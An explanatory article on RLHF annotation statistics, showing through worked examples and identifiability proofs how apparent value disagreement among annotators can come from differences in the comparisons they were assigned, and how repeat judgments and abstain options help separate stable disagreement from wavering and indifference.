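# Telling real value disagreement among annotators apart from differences in which comparisons they saw

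## How can annotators seem to disagree when they only saw different comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. A person, called an annotator, sees a prompt with two responses, together called a comparison, and chooses the better response. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

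Annotators often make different choices, and some developers want to preserve those differences instead of averaging them away. They build pluralistic reward models, which represent the preferences of several people or groups. To do this, they need to know which differences in choices reflect different values. Most annotators judge comparisons that few or no other people judge, so two annotators whose choices differ may hold different values, or they may hold the same values and have judged different material. Seeing different comparisons can also hide real differences in values.

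### From choices to scores

PRISM is a dataset of conversations between a demographically diverse group of participants and various language models. In one comparison, two models respond to a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this comparison as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics behind the method.

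Developers ask annotators to choose between responses because judging a response is much easier than writing a better one, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Some interfaces allow ties and others force a choice, and many record how much better the preferred response is. Developers usually hire a vendor and agree with it on detailed instructions that outsiders rarely see. Whatever the interface, almost everyone reduces the answers to one chosen and one rejected response per comparison.

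The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(annotator chooses response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three units gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

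Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the formula's result, so only differences in reward are identifiable from choices, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them. The formula also has no term for the person choosing. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators share one preference.

### Why most comparisons have one judge or a few

A single comparison took a contractor about ten minutes for OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web. If everyone shares one preference, a first opinion on a new comparison is usually worth more than a second opinion on an old one, so developers have favored paying for new comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF, found that taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers' own judgments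 from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

OpenAI followed the same practice for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that there were about 40 contractors and that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor "for cost reasons". The researchers acknowledged that several labels per example could help find the places where contractors disagree. Single labels looked economical because contractors were assumed to share a preference, but they also made that assumption hard to check.

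Some later datasets collect several judgments per comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset that required three to five annotators for each one. But its more than 40,000 comparisons were spread across more than 6,400 people, so each person made roughly 20 to 30 judgments on average. The team also kept only the three most similar judgments of each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those three lay far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but it removes much of the evidence needed to study disagreement. Other large datasets often lack that evidence from the start because they are anonymous or hold too few comparisons per person to estimate anyone's preferences separately, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous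 Preferences* (2026) points out.

Which annotator judges which comparison is rarely random. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT labelers to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge. Wang and colleagues sent code to people with software experience and foreign-language prompts to people fluent in the language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Its organizers used wording borrowed from PRISM to ask annotators in five countries to talk to the model about something related to their values, so each annotator's values helped determine which comparisons they saw.

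### A worked example

Suppose all annotators share one rule about length. On technical prompts, the longer response scores 1.5 reward units higher than the shorter one because the detail is useful. On casual prompts, it scores 1.0 lower because the extra detail is unwanted. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator picks the longer response 81.8% of the time on technical prompts and 26.9% of the time on casual ones.

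Now let annotator A receive 90% technical prompts and annotator B only 10%. Over all their comparisons they pick the longer response at these rates:

A: 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.763

B: 0.1 × 0.818 + 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.324

A appears to prefer long answers and B short ones, although their values are identical. If they swapped piles, their rates would swap too. A significance test would not reveal the mistake. With 100 comparisons each, the 44-point gap is about seven times its standard error, and collecting more comparisons under the same assignment would only make an analyst more certain of a disagreement that does not exist.

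Annotator C follows the opposite rule. For C, the longer response loses 1.5 units on technical prompts and gains 1.0 on casual ones. But C happens to see only casual prompts, so C picks the longer response 73.1% of the time, within about three percentage points of A's rate.

| Annotator | Picks longer, technical prompts | Picks longer, casual prompts | Share of technical prompts seen | Picks longer, overall |
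|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 27% | 90% | 76% |
| B | 82% | 27% | 10% | 32% |
| C | 18% (never observed) | 73% | 0% | 73% |

A and B agree about everything, and C disagrees with both of them on every type of prompt, even though A and C look similar in the last column and B looks different.

A reward model can reproduce this mistake. If a developer fits a separate model to each annotator, with one weight for reply length and no information about the type of prompt, the fitted weights are +1.17 for A, −0.74 for B and +1.00 for C. A system personalized with these weights would give A long replies to casual remarks, which A dislikes, and B short replies to technical questions, which B dislikes.

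*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out the general mechanism. Bradley–Terry training minimizes the average gap between predicted and actual choice probabilities, with each comparison counted in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. If the model is flexible enough to express the true pattern, then with unlimited data the best fit is right for every comparison that occurs, whatever the proportions. It may still be wrong for comparisons that never occur. If the model is too simple, the best fit is a compromise that depends on the mix of comparisons. The single length weight is a compromise of this kind, and it differs between A and B because they saw different comparisons.

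The problem in the example is easy to fix by recording the type of prompt. Out of 100 comparisons, A would have about 10 casual ones and would pick the longer response in about 3 of them, while B would have 90 and pick it in about 24. These rates roughly match, so the apparent disagreement between A and B disappears. Recording prompt type also shows that C differs from them, picking the longer response in 73 of 100 casual comparisons. A's ten casual comparisons are only weak evidence, however, and C's behavior on technical prompts remains unknown. The fix also depends on someone guessing that "technical or casual" is the feature to record. If two annotators share neither comparisons nor relevant features, no amount of data will show whether they disagree.

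Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, studied a related case in which the annotators' identities are missing. Two simulated annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, judge cups of random temperature, with no record of who judged which pair. A reward model that assumes a single annotator learns to favor lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. Similarly, when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones, the model learned to write medium-length sentences. Both coffee drinkers sampled the same range of cups, so recording their names would have revealed the split. For A, B and C, the names are known, but the overall rates are still misleading.

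### The same problem in real data

Wang and colleagues ran into this difficulty in HelpSteer3-Preference, where annotators rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Ratings clustered near −2 and +2 for general, scientific and code prompts, but near zero for multilingual prompts. A different vendor recruited the multilingual annotators, and they may have been milder judges, perhaps because the other vendor trained its annotators to give strong ratings. But the multilingual prompts might also have been easier, so that the two responses differed less in quality. Wang and colleagues offer both explanations and do not decide between them.

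The description of the data gives some evidence that the annotators caused the difference and some that the prompts did. The code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, ShareGPT, yet the code ratings show the strong pattern of the vendor that handled them. This suggests that the annotators caused the difference. However, an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, also drew on ShareGPT and has the mild pattern, which suggests that the prompts did. A few hundred comparisons judged by both vendors' annotators would have been better evidence than either of these observations.

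Preferences for length vary similarly between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly human choices go along with traits of the responses, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relation. Wordiness scored 0.16 in data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. In MultiPref, a dataset with paid annotators, it scored 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert judgments and 0.37 for both sets of non-expert ones. The experts and non-experts in MultiPref judged the same comparisons, so differences in the prompts cannot explain the gap between them. The larger gap between MultiPref and Chatbot Arena is harder to explain, because the people, the prompts and the models that wrote the responses all differ.

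### Crossed, nested and partly overlapping designs

What an analyst can learn depends on the overlap, the extent to which different annotators judge the same comparisons, or at least comparisons with the same relevant features. In a crossed design every annotator judges every comparison. In a nested design each annotator has a separate set. Many collections fall in between. With two annotators and six comparisons the three arrangements look like this:

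| Design | Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | First | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| | Second | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Nested | First | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| | Second | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Partly overlapping | First | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| | Second | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Crossed designs, in which all annotators rate the same items, exist mostly on a small scale, as checks. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared the same 150 pairs of responses. PRISM is nested. Each of its conversations belongs to one participant, so no two annotators rate the same item, as Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?*. MultiPref overlaps in part, with two crowdworkers and two experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons. *WebGPT* gave about 100 comparisons to all its labelers to monitor agreement.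 At ten minutes each, those comparisons take roughly 17 hours per labeler.

### What a difference in choices can reflect

When two annotators choose the longer response, or the more cautious one, at different rates, at least five things may lie behind it.

- The assignment gave them different material, as it did A and B.
- One or both of them waver. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without sight of their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time.
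- The interface forced a choice. An annotator who finds two responses equally good, or equally bad, has to pick one anyway if there is no button for a tie. Lambert gives the eight-point scale behind Anthropic's early Claude models as an example of a scale with no middle.
- They read the task differently. The Community Alignment organizers told annotators to rely solely on their own opinion, while many other projects supply a rubric and want it applied. Two people with the same tastes will part ways if one follows the rubric and the other follows the tastes.
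- They hold different values.

Apparent disagreement can have several causes at once. Having two people judge the same comparison rules out only one of them, that they were assigned different comparisons. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) treat stable differences, wavering and forced choices as separate quantities, and cite earlier work that traces much disagreement to vague tasks and response habits.

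Here, two people have a "value disagreement" if they would stably choose differently on the same comparison because they weigh things differently. "Stably" excludes wavering and coin-flips between equals, and "the same comparison" excludes differences in which comparisons they were assigned. "Because they weigh things differently" excludes misread instructions and differences in knowledge. For example, an annotator who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president may prefer Flan-T5-XXL's answer while caring about accuracy as much as anyone. The definition covers tastes as well as ethics, so a lasting preference for short answers counts. By this definition, A and B have no value disagreement, and A and C have one on both types of prompt.

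## What stays unknowable when annotators share no comparisons?

Annotator C in the worked example never judged a technical prompt, so we can't tell from C's choices how C would judge one. The same problem arises for any two annotators whose comparisons do not overlap, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not solve it. To prove this, we only need to show that a world where the annotators agree about everything and a world where they conflict can produce the same data.

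### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose annotator D judges only replies to medical questions and annotator E judges only replies to political ones. Each comparison pairs a hedged reply with a blunt one. D picks the hedged reply 73% of the time and E 27%.

In the first world, D and E share one reward function. It puts the hedged reply one unit ahead on medical questions and one unit behind on political ones. In the second world, D likes hedging on every topic and E dislikes it on every topic. The chances of picking the hedged reply are then:

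| World | Annotator | Medical questions | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared function | D | 73% (observed) | 27% |
| | E | 73% | 27% (observed) |
| Two functions | D | 73% (observed) | 73% |
| | E | 27% | 27% (observed) |

The observed choices have the same probabilities in both worlds. If D picks the hedged answer twice and then the blunt one, and E picks the blunt answer twice, the probability of that record is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 7.7%, in either world.

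The general proof assumes that no prompt appears in both annotators' sets and that each choice depends only on that annotator's rewards for the two responses.

1. The probability of a dataset is a product with one factor per choice. D's factors contain only D's rewards for responses that D saw, and E's factors contain only E's rewards for responses that E saw.
2. Take any two reward functions for D and E, however badly they conflict. Build a third function that copies D's rewards on the responses D saw and E's rewards on the responses E saw. No response is in both sets, so the two halves never contradict each other.
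3. Give this third function to both annotators. Every factor keeps its value, and so does the product.

For any two annotators who conflict, there is therefore a possible world in which they agree completely and every dataset is exactly as likely as before. The construction also works in reverse. If D and E share one reward function, flipping D's rewards on everything only E saw and E's rewards on everything only D saw makes them disagree without changing the probability of any dataset.

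A statistical test that wrongly reports disagreement 5% of the time in the first world will also report it 5% of the time in the second, where the disagreement is real. An analyst who starts with even odds between the two worlds will still have even odds after seeing a million choices. Having D repeat every comparison a thousand times would give precise estimates of D's choice probabilities on medical questions but no information about political ones. The proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula, so a more realistic model of choice would not help.

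The proof takes the assignment of comparisons to annotators as given. If annotators pick their own topics, as they did for the Community Alignment dataset, their choices may carry information about their values. To use that information, an analyst needs an assumption about how values affect which topics people choose.

A little overlap in the comparisons annotators saw may not be enough to tell whether they really disagree. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) studied tests of whether two populations choose with the same probabilities. They proved that no such test is reliable if each population judges each pair at most once and the analyst assumes nothing about how the probabilities for different pairs are related. Under these conditions, any test's worst-case rates of false alarms and missed differences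 add up to at least one half.

Suppose one population flips a fair coin on every pair. A second population either does the same or has a firm preference on every pair, with the preferred side varying from pair to pair in no pattern. If each population judges each pair only once, the second population's choices look like coin flips either way. Once each population judges every pair at least twice, firm preferences show up as repeated answers, and the test that Rastogi and colleagues designed can detect large enough differences.

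### Senators and voters on separate scales

Political scientists ran into a version of this problem when they tried to measure how close legislators stand to the public. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, analyze it for US senators, who vote on bills, and survey respondents, who answer questions. In their model, person i has a position xᵢ on a single left–right line, and

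P(person i says yes to item j) = Φ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic function. The number βⱼ measures how sharply the item divides left from right, and a higher αⱼ makes a yes less likely. A yes and a no are equally likely at the position αⱼ/βⱼ, called the cut point.

Lewis and Tausanovitch sort the possible datasets into four types, which have direct counterparts in annotation:

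| Type | What the two groups share | Political example | Annotation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing | Senators vote on bills, respondents answer unrelated questions | Two vendors with separate staff and separate comparisons |
| II | Items | Respondents say how they would vote on actual Senate bills | Both vendors' annotators judge some of the same comparisons |
| III | People | Some members of the House move to the Senate | Some annotators work for both vendors |
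| IV | Items and people | Both kinds of link | Both kinds of link |

For type I, the log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of positions and item values fits the data, splits into two parts:

ℓ(all data) = ℓ(respondents' answers) + ℓ(senators' votes)

The two parts share no unknown quantities, so an analyst can fit each separately and change one without affecting the other. For example, the analyst can shift and stretch the senators' whole scale. Let the new positions x\* satisfy x = δ₁ + δ₂x\*, for any δ₁ and any nonzero δ₂. If the item values change to α\* = α − δ₁β and β\* = δ₂β, then β\*x\* − α\* equals βx − α, so the probability of every vote stays the same.

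For example, a senator at position 1 votes yes on a bill with β = 2 and α = 1 with probability Φ(2 × 1 − 1) = Φ(1), about 84%. If we double every senator's position and add 3 (δ₁ = −1.5 and δ₂ = 0.5), the senator moves to 5, the bill's values become β\* = 1 and α\* = 4, and the probability is Φ(1 × 5 − 4), still 84%. The bill's cut point has moved with the senator, from 0.5 to 4. Since respondents never voted on that bill, their part of the likelihood doesn't change. We can therefore tell from the votes which senators are to the right of others, but not whether senators as a group are to the right of the public.

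A single shared item is enough to determine the shift and the stretch if both groups respond to it in the same way. That assumption failed when Lewis and Tausanovitch tested it. Using shared people requires a similar assumption. A member who moves from the House to the Senate links the two chambers only if that member's views stayed the same, and an annotator who has worked for two vendors links them only if the second vendor's training did not change how that annotator judges.

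The political version leaves less unknown than the two-worlds proof does. Its model puts everyone on one line, so only two numbers are missing, the shift and the stretch. An unrestricted reward function has no such line, so D's rewards for political replies could be anything.

### Weaker people or a harder task

Sharing some parts of a design can hide that other parts are separate. *Juggling Judging Ambiguity* (Linacre, 1991) gives an example from a conference. Four people perform Task X and four other people perform Task Y. Judge A rates all eight on the same three items, and judge B rates five of them on those items. The ratings average 2.4 for Task X and 3.0 for Task Y.

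Although the judges and items are the same throughout, we can't use the ratings to compare the ability of all eight people, because nobody performed both tasks. The people who did Task X may be less able, or Task X may be harder. They may even be more able, if Task X is hard enough to outweigh their advantage. All of these explanations fit the ratings equally well. If the organizers had noticed in time, they could have asked a few people to do both tasks.

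Once the data are collected, an analyst must assume either that the tasks are equally difficult, so that the gap measures ability, or that the groups of people are equally able, so that it measures difficulty. Linacre recommends trying both. He reports that when supervisors rate their own trainees, comparing the two analyses often suggests that the trainees are similar and the supervisors differ in strictness. That conclusion is plausible for trainees who have just finished the same course, but it depends on knowledge of the course as well as the ratings.

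Linacre's example now appears in the manual for Facets, a program for analyzing ratings. The relevant page, Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, explains that separation between parts of a design does not affect standard errors or measures of fit, so the usual diagnostics look normal. Its sample output is in logits, the same units as Bradley–Terry rewards. Students 1 and 2 belong to one connected part of the data and have abilities of 0.09 and −2.25. Student 11 belongs to another part and has an ability of −0.45. The 2.34-logit gap between students 1 and 2 is a real estimate, but the 0.54-logit gap between students 1 and 11 is arbitrary, because raising or lowering everyone in one part by the same amount would not change the fit.

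Facets warns its users when this happens. A developer who fits separate reward models to annotators who share no comparisons gets equally precise numbers, but nothing in ordinary training code would trigger a warning.

### What changes when people compare instead of rate

Ratings also mix up the quality of the material with the leniency of the judge. Suppose annotator k's rating of a response is its reward plus a personal bonus bₖ, which is high for a generous annotator and low for a harsh one. When that annotator compares two responses, the bonus cancels:

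(r₁ + bₖ) − (r₂ + bₖ) = r₁ − r₂

An advantage of comparisons is that a harsh annotator and a generous one with the same preferences make the same choices, apart from chance. But two other differences between annotators do not cancel out.

One of them is how decisive each annotator is. Let sₖ measure how strongly annotator k's choices follow the difference in rewards:

P(annotator k chooses response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sₖ(r₁ − r₂)))

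Choices depend only on the product of annotator k's decisiveness (sₖ) and the reward difference between the responses. Suppose one annotator picks the better response 82% of the time and another, who saw different comparisons, picks it 62% of the time. The second annotator may be equally decisive but have judged responses only a third as far apart in reward (0.5 units instead of 1.5), or may be a third as decisive and have judged responses that were just as far apart. The mild multilingual ratings in HelpSteer3-Preference are ambiguous in the same way.

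*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalizing models, describes this ambiguity for a reward that adds up weighted features of a response. Multiplying all the weights and the "temperature", which measures how random the choices are, by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper resolves this by requiring the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to one. If one annotator's choices imply strengths of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and another's imply 1 and 0.5, both annotators have weights of two thirds and one third under this rule, and the first is more consistent. The first annotator might instead care twice as much about both features, but the rule excludes that possibility by convention.

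Market researchers know the same limitation. Bacon and Lenk (2012), in *Augmenting discrete-choice data to identify common preference scales for inter-subject analyses*, note that choices can show how each person ranks the options but not how intensely one person wants something compared with another. They therefore also collect ratings and correct them for how each person uses the rating scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly adds two coarse quality labels to preference data when training reward models that predict both an average reward and its spread, because preferences alone cannot identify such models.

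The more serious gap for value disagreement is in how annotators weigh features. Suppose two annotators see only comparisons between a long, cautious response and a short, blunt one, and the responses differ by one unit on both features. One annotator gives length a weight of 1.5 and caution no weight, and the other does the reverse. Both pick the long, cautious response 82% of the time. On a comparison between a long, blunt response and a short, cautious one, the first annotator would pick the long response 82% of the time and the second only 18%. Even having both annotators judge the same comparisons would not reveal this conflict if length and caution always came together.

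According to *The Missing Coefficients*, two sets of weights β and β′ predict the same choices exactly when (β − β′) · d = 0 for every comparison in the data, where d lists the differences between the two responses, one for each feature. In the example, β − β′ is (1.5, −1.5) and d is always (1, 1), so the product is zero. Identifying all the weights requires comparisons that vary the features in enough independent ways that only β = β′ satisfies the condition. A feature that is the same for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, has a difference of zero, so its weight doesn't affect the predicted choice.

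### Connectedness

Whether the parts of a dataset can go on one scale depends partly on which responses were compared. The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for every response and a line between any two that someone compared. The graph is connected if a path of lines leads from any dot to any other. Estimating Bradley–Terry rewards from actual choices requires a stronger condition. If each line is an arrow from winner to loser, it must be possible to get from any response to any other by following the arrows. Such a graph is "strongly connected", and *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that its best-fitting rewards are unique apart from an added constant.

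The arrows matter because one-sided results show which item is better but not by how much. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, found such a case in Olympic skating scores. Every judge gave each of the top five performances 58 or 59 points out of 60, and no other performance received more than 58. The scores showed that the five were better, but not how much better on the model's scale. Linacre had used the dataset for ten years before noticing this. Similarly, if an annotator always picks the longer response, the best-fitting weight for length is infinite.

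Chen, Hartline and Zoeter (2023), in *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, apply the same idea to exams in which each student answers a random selection of questions. They treat each answer as a contest between student and question and grade the exam with a Bradley–Terry model. This works well when students share some of their questions. In simulations with 35 students who each answered 10 of 22 questions, simple averaging misjudged the unluckiest student's grade by about 13 percentage points, and the model-based method by about 1.6. With an unlimited supply of questions, no two students share any, and the model-based grades are the same as simple averages.

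It matters whether a connected graph comes from one annotator or from several pooled together. Suppose a prompt has four responses, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. One annotator compares *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, and another compares *c* with *d*. The pooled graph is connected, so an analyst who assumes that both annotators share one reward function can estimate it for all four responses. But the connection depends on that assumption, so it can't be used to test it. The first annotator's graph links *a*, *b* and *c*, the second's links *c* and *d*, and no pair of responses is linked in both. One annotator's comparisons don't link that annotator to anyone else, no matter how many there are or how well they connect the responses.

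Suppose the second annotator instead compares *a* with *d* and *d* with *c*. The annotators still share no comparison, but each one's graph now links *a* to *c*. If the first annotator's choices put *a* one unit above *b* and *b* one unit above *c*, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the first annotator would choose *a* over *c* 88% of the time. If the second annotator's choices put *a* one unit below *d* and *d* one unit below *c*, the model implies 12% for the second annotator. The model can be used to detect this disagreement because both annotators judged *a* and *c*, though never against each other. The two-worlds proof excludes this case by requiring that the annotators see separate prompts, as they usually do when each prompt has only two responses and one judge.

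The problem is harder when the data don't record which annotator made each comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews results on data that mix several hidden groups, each with its own rewards. Two groups are identifiable in all but exceptional cases if there are at least five items and people compare every pair. A prompt with only two responses does not meet that condition.

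Judges can be linked even when no two of them judge the same piece of work. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) describes a plan in which 32 people each write three essays and 12 judges rate eight essays each. Each essay is rated once, which takes 96 ratings instead of the 1,152 needed if every judge rated every essay. The plan is still connected because different judges rate essays by the same person, and the model assumes that a person's ability is the same in all three essays. The estimates are less precise, however. In preference data, a prompt judged once has no author whose ability carries over to other prompts. Something else has to recur, such as a feature of the responses, and the analyst has to assume that it means the same thing each time.

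### Assumptions that separate the two worlds

The two-worlds proof holds only if the analyst assumes nothing about how rewards on one prompt relate to rewards on another. Such an assumption would settle whether D and E disagree, but the answer depends on which assumption the analyst makes. If each annotator's attitude to hedging is the same on every topic, the first world is impossible and D and E disagree. If all annotators share one reward function, the second world is impossible and they agree. D and E's choices fit both assumptions equally well. The assumption of a constant attitude to hedging resembles the single length weight that made A and B seem to disagree.

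Unlike the other assumptions, random assignment is one a developer can make true. If a coin flip had sent each comparison to D or E, both would have received medical and political questions in similar proportions. A conflict over hedging could then stay hidden only if it happened to fall on the comparisons that each annotator did not receive, which becomes less likely as more comparisons are assigned. Random assignment would still reveal only differences in D's and E's average choices, so disagreements in opposite directions on different kinds of prompts could cancel out if nobody had recorded the kinds.

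## When people split on the same comparison, is it a difference in values?

If ten annotators judge the same comparison and split five to five, differences in which comparisons they saw can't explain the split. They may hold different values, but they may also all be torn between the responses, or have no preference and choose only because the interface requires it.

A developer would want to treat these cases differently. If everyone wavers, the average of many choices summarizes their view well. If there are two firm camps, the average represents neither, and a pluralistic reward model could serve each camp better. If nobody has a preference, the choices contain no information about values, and the developer should ask a different question or drop the comparison.

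### Three worlds with a 50–50 split

Saravanan and colleagues give a model that separates these cases. On any one comparison, each annotator has a stable chance of strictly preferring response 1 and a stable chance of strictly preferring response 2. The remaining chance is that they have no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and pairs they can't compare. An annotator's lean, m, is the chance of preferring response 1 minus the chance of preferring response 2. If those chances are 60% and 20%, the lean is 0.4.

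Three quantities then describe how a population of annotators sees the comparison:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of everyone's leans. It runs from −1 (everyone always prefers response 2) to 1 (everyone always prefers response 1).
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean and reaches 1 if half the annotators always prefer response 1 and half always prefer response 2.
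- The no-preference share, α, is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator has no strict preference when asked.

When the interface forces a choice, the model assumes that annotators without a preference pick either response with equal chances. The share of annotators who choose response 1 is then (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so one forced choice per person reveals only the average direction. Three very different worlds all have μ = 0 and produce a 50–50 split:

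| World | τ | α | One forced choice each | Same person asked twice | With an abstain option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | Answers match half the time | Nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | Answers always match | Nobody abstains |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | Answers match half the time | Everyone abstains |

### How much a forced choice leaves open

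For splits other than 50–50, Saravanan and colleagues prove exactly which combinations of τ and α remain possible:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limit on α holds because the average lean can be μ only if the share of strict preferences is at least μ. The limit on τ holds because a lean lies between −1 and 1, so its square is at most its absolute value, which is at most the annotator's chance of having a strict preference. The average squared lean across annotators is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance, τ.

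Suppose 70% of annotators choose response 1, so μ is 0.4. Persistent disagreement could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and the no-preference share anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Only a unanimous result determines both quantities, and in that case both are zero. Collecting more forced choices from new people would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not narrow either range. If two explanations imply the same μ, any method of choosing between them from such data will be wrong at least half the time when one of them is true.

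These results make forced choice look better than it is because they assume that annotators without a preference are equally likely to pick either response. Suppose half of all annotators have no preference and 80% of those click the response on the left. If the other half are evenly divided, the left response gets 65% of the choices. A developer can cancel this bias by randomizing which response appears on the left, but that doesn't help if annotators without a preference tend to click the longer response.

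### Asking the same person twice

If annotators judge the same comparison twice, an analyst can measure persistent disagreement by comparing how often two people disagree with each other with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer.

Let p be an annotator's chance of picking response 1, including any random picks. Write "mean" for an average over annotators.

1. One annotator's two answers differ if they pick response 1 and then response 2, or the reverse. The chance is 2p(1 − p). Averaged over annotators, this is 2·mean(p) − 2·mean(p²).
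2. Two randomly chosen annotators each pick response 1 with chance mean(p). Their answers differ with chance 2·mean(p) − 2·mean(p)².
3. Subtracting the within-person rate from the between-person rate leaves 2·mean(p²) − 2·mean(p)², which is twice the variance of p.
4. An annotator's lean is m = 2p − 1, so the variance of m is four times the variance of p. The gap is therefore half of τ:

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ/2

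Suppose two people disagree 40% of the time and one person disagrees with their own earlier answer 25% of the time. The gap is 15 percentage points, so τ = 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. If wavering were the only source of disagreement, the two rates would be equal and τ would be zero. Here, stable differences between people account for 15 of the 40 points, or three eighths of the disagreement.

A τ of 0.30 can arise with or without a group of annotators who firmly prefer response 2. At least two quite different populations fit the rates of 40% and 25%, apart from rounding. In the first, 82% of annotators pick response 1 in 85% of their judgments, and the other 18% pick response 2 just as often. In the second, half the annotators always pick response 1 and the other half pick it 45% of the time, so the stable difference is between people who have made up their minds and people who are close to indifferent.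 A third judgment from each annotator would help to distinguish the two populations, because about 11% of annotators would pick response 2 all three times in the first and about 8% in the second.

The calculation can also work on data with few judgments per comparison, because the identity holds for each comparison and therefore for averages over many. With two people's judgments and one repeat on each of several hundred comparisons, an analyst can estimate the average τ but can't tell which comparisons have the most persistent disagreement.

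### What an abstain option adds

Repeats can't show whether annotators who waver are torn between the responses or don't care. In the example with τ = 0.30, up to half of the choices could come from people with no preference. An abstain option helps distinguish the two cases because the share of annotators who use it estimates α directly. The average direction is then the share choosing response 1 minus the share choosing response 2. But the abstain option alone can't separate two firm camps from a population that wavers, since nobody abstains in either. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and an abstain option together identify all three quantities.

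A single abstain button still mixes people who find the responses equally good with people who find them impossible to compare. Separate buttons would distinguish the two groups. If annotators can abstain on both occasions, researchers can also check whether the same people keep abstaining and whether those people tend to prefer different responses from the rest when they do choose.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory on 360 simulated comparisons. A third had little persistent disagreement and few people without a preference, a third had high persistent disagreement, and a third had many people without a preference. All three groups had the same set of average directions. A program had to decide whether to average the choices, personalize the model or ask for more information. With forced choices alone, it did no better than chance. Adding repeats let it recognize the comparisons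 with high persistent disagreement, but it mistook those with many indifferent people for ordinary noise. Adding only an abstain option let it recognize the indifference, but it then mistook persistent disagreement for noise. With both additions, it reliably made the right decision for all three groups.

The simulation confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real annotators, because its data came from the model's own assumptions rather than human judgments. It also used 512 forced choices per comparison, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference required three to five annotators. It did not involve training a reward model.

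### Memory, changes of mind and different readings

The identity assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent, apart from the annotator's stable lean, but this fails if annotators remember their first answer. Suppose everyone has the same lean and picks response 1 72% of the time. Two people then disagree 40% of the time, and one person's two answers would also differ 40% of the time if both were fresh judgments. But if annotators remember and repeat their earlier answer in three cases out of eight, the within-person rate falls to 25%. The analyst would calculate τ = 0.30, as before, even though the population has no persistent disagreement.

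Changes of mind cause the opposite error. Suppose annotators form two equal and firm camps, and one in ten people switches sides between sessions. Two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time, and the same person's answers differ between sessions 10% of the time. The formula puts the persistent share of disagreement at 0.8, although it was 1 on each occasion. Shortening the gap between sessions leaves less time for opinions to change but makes memory more of a problem.

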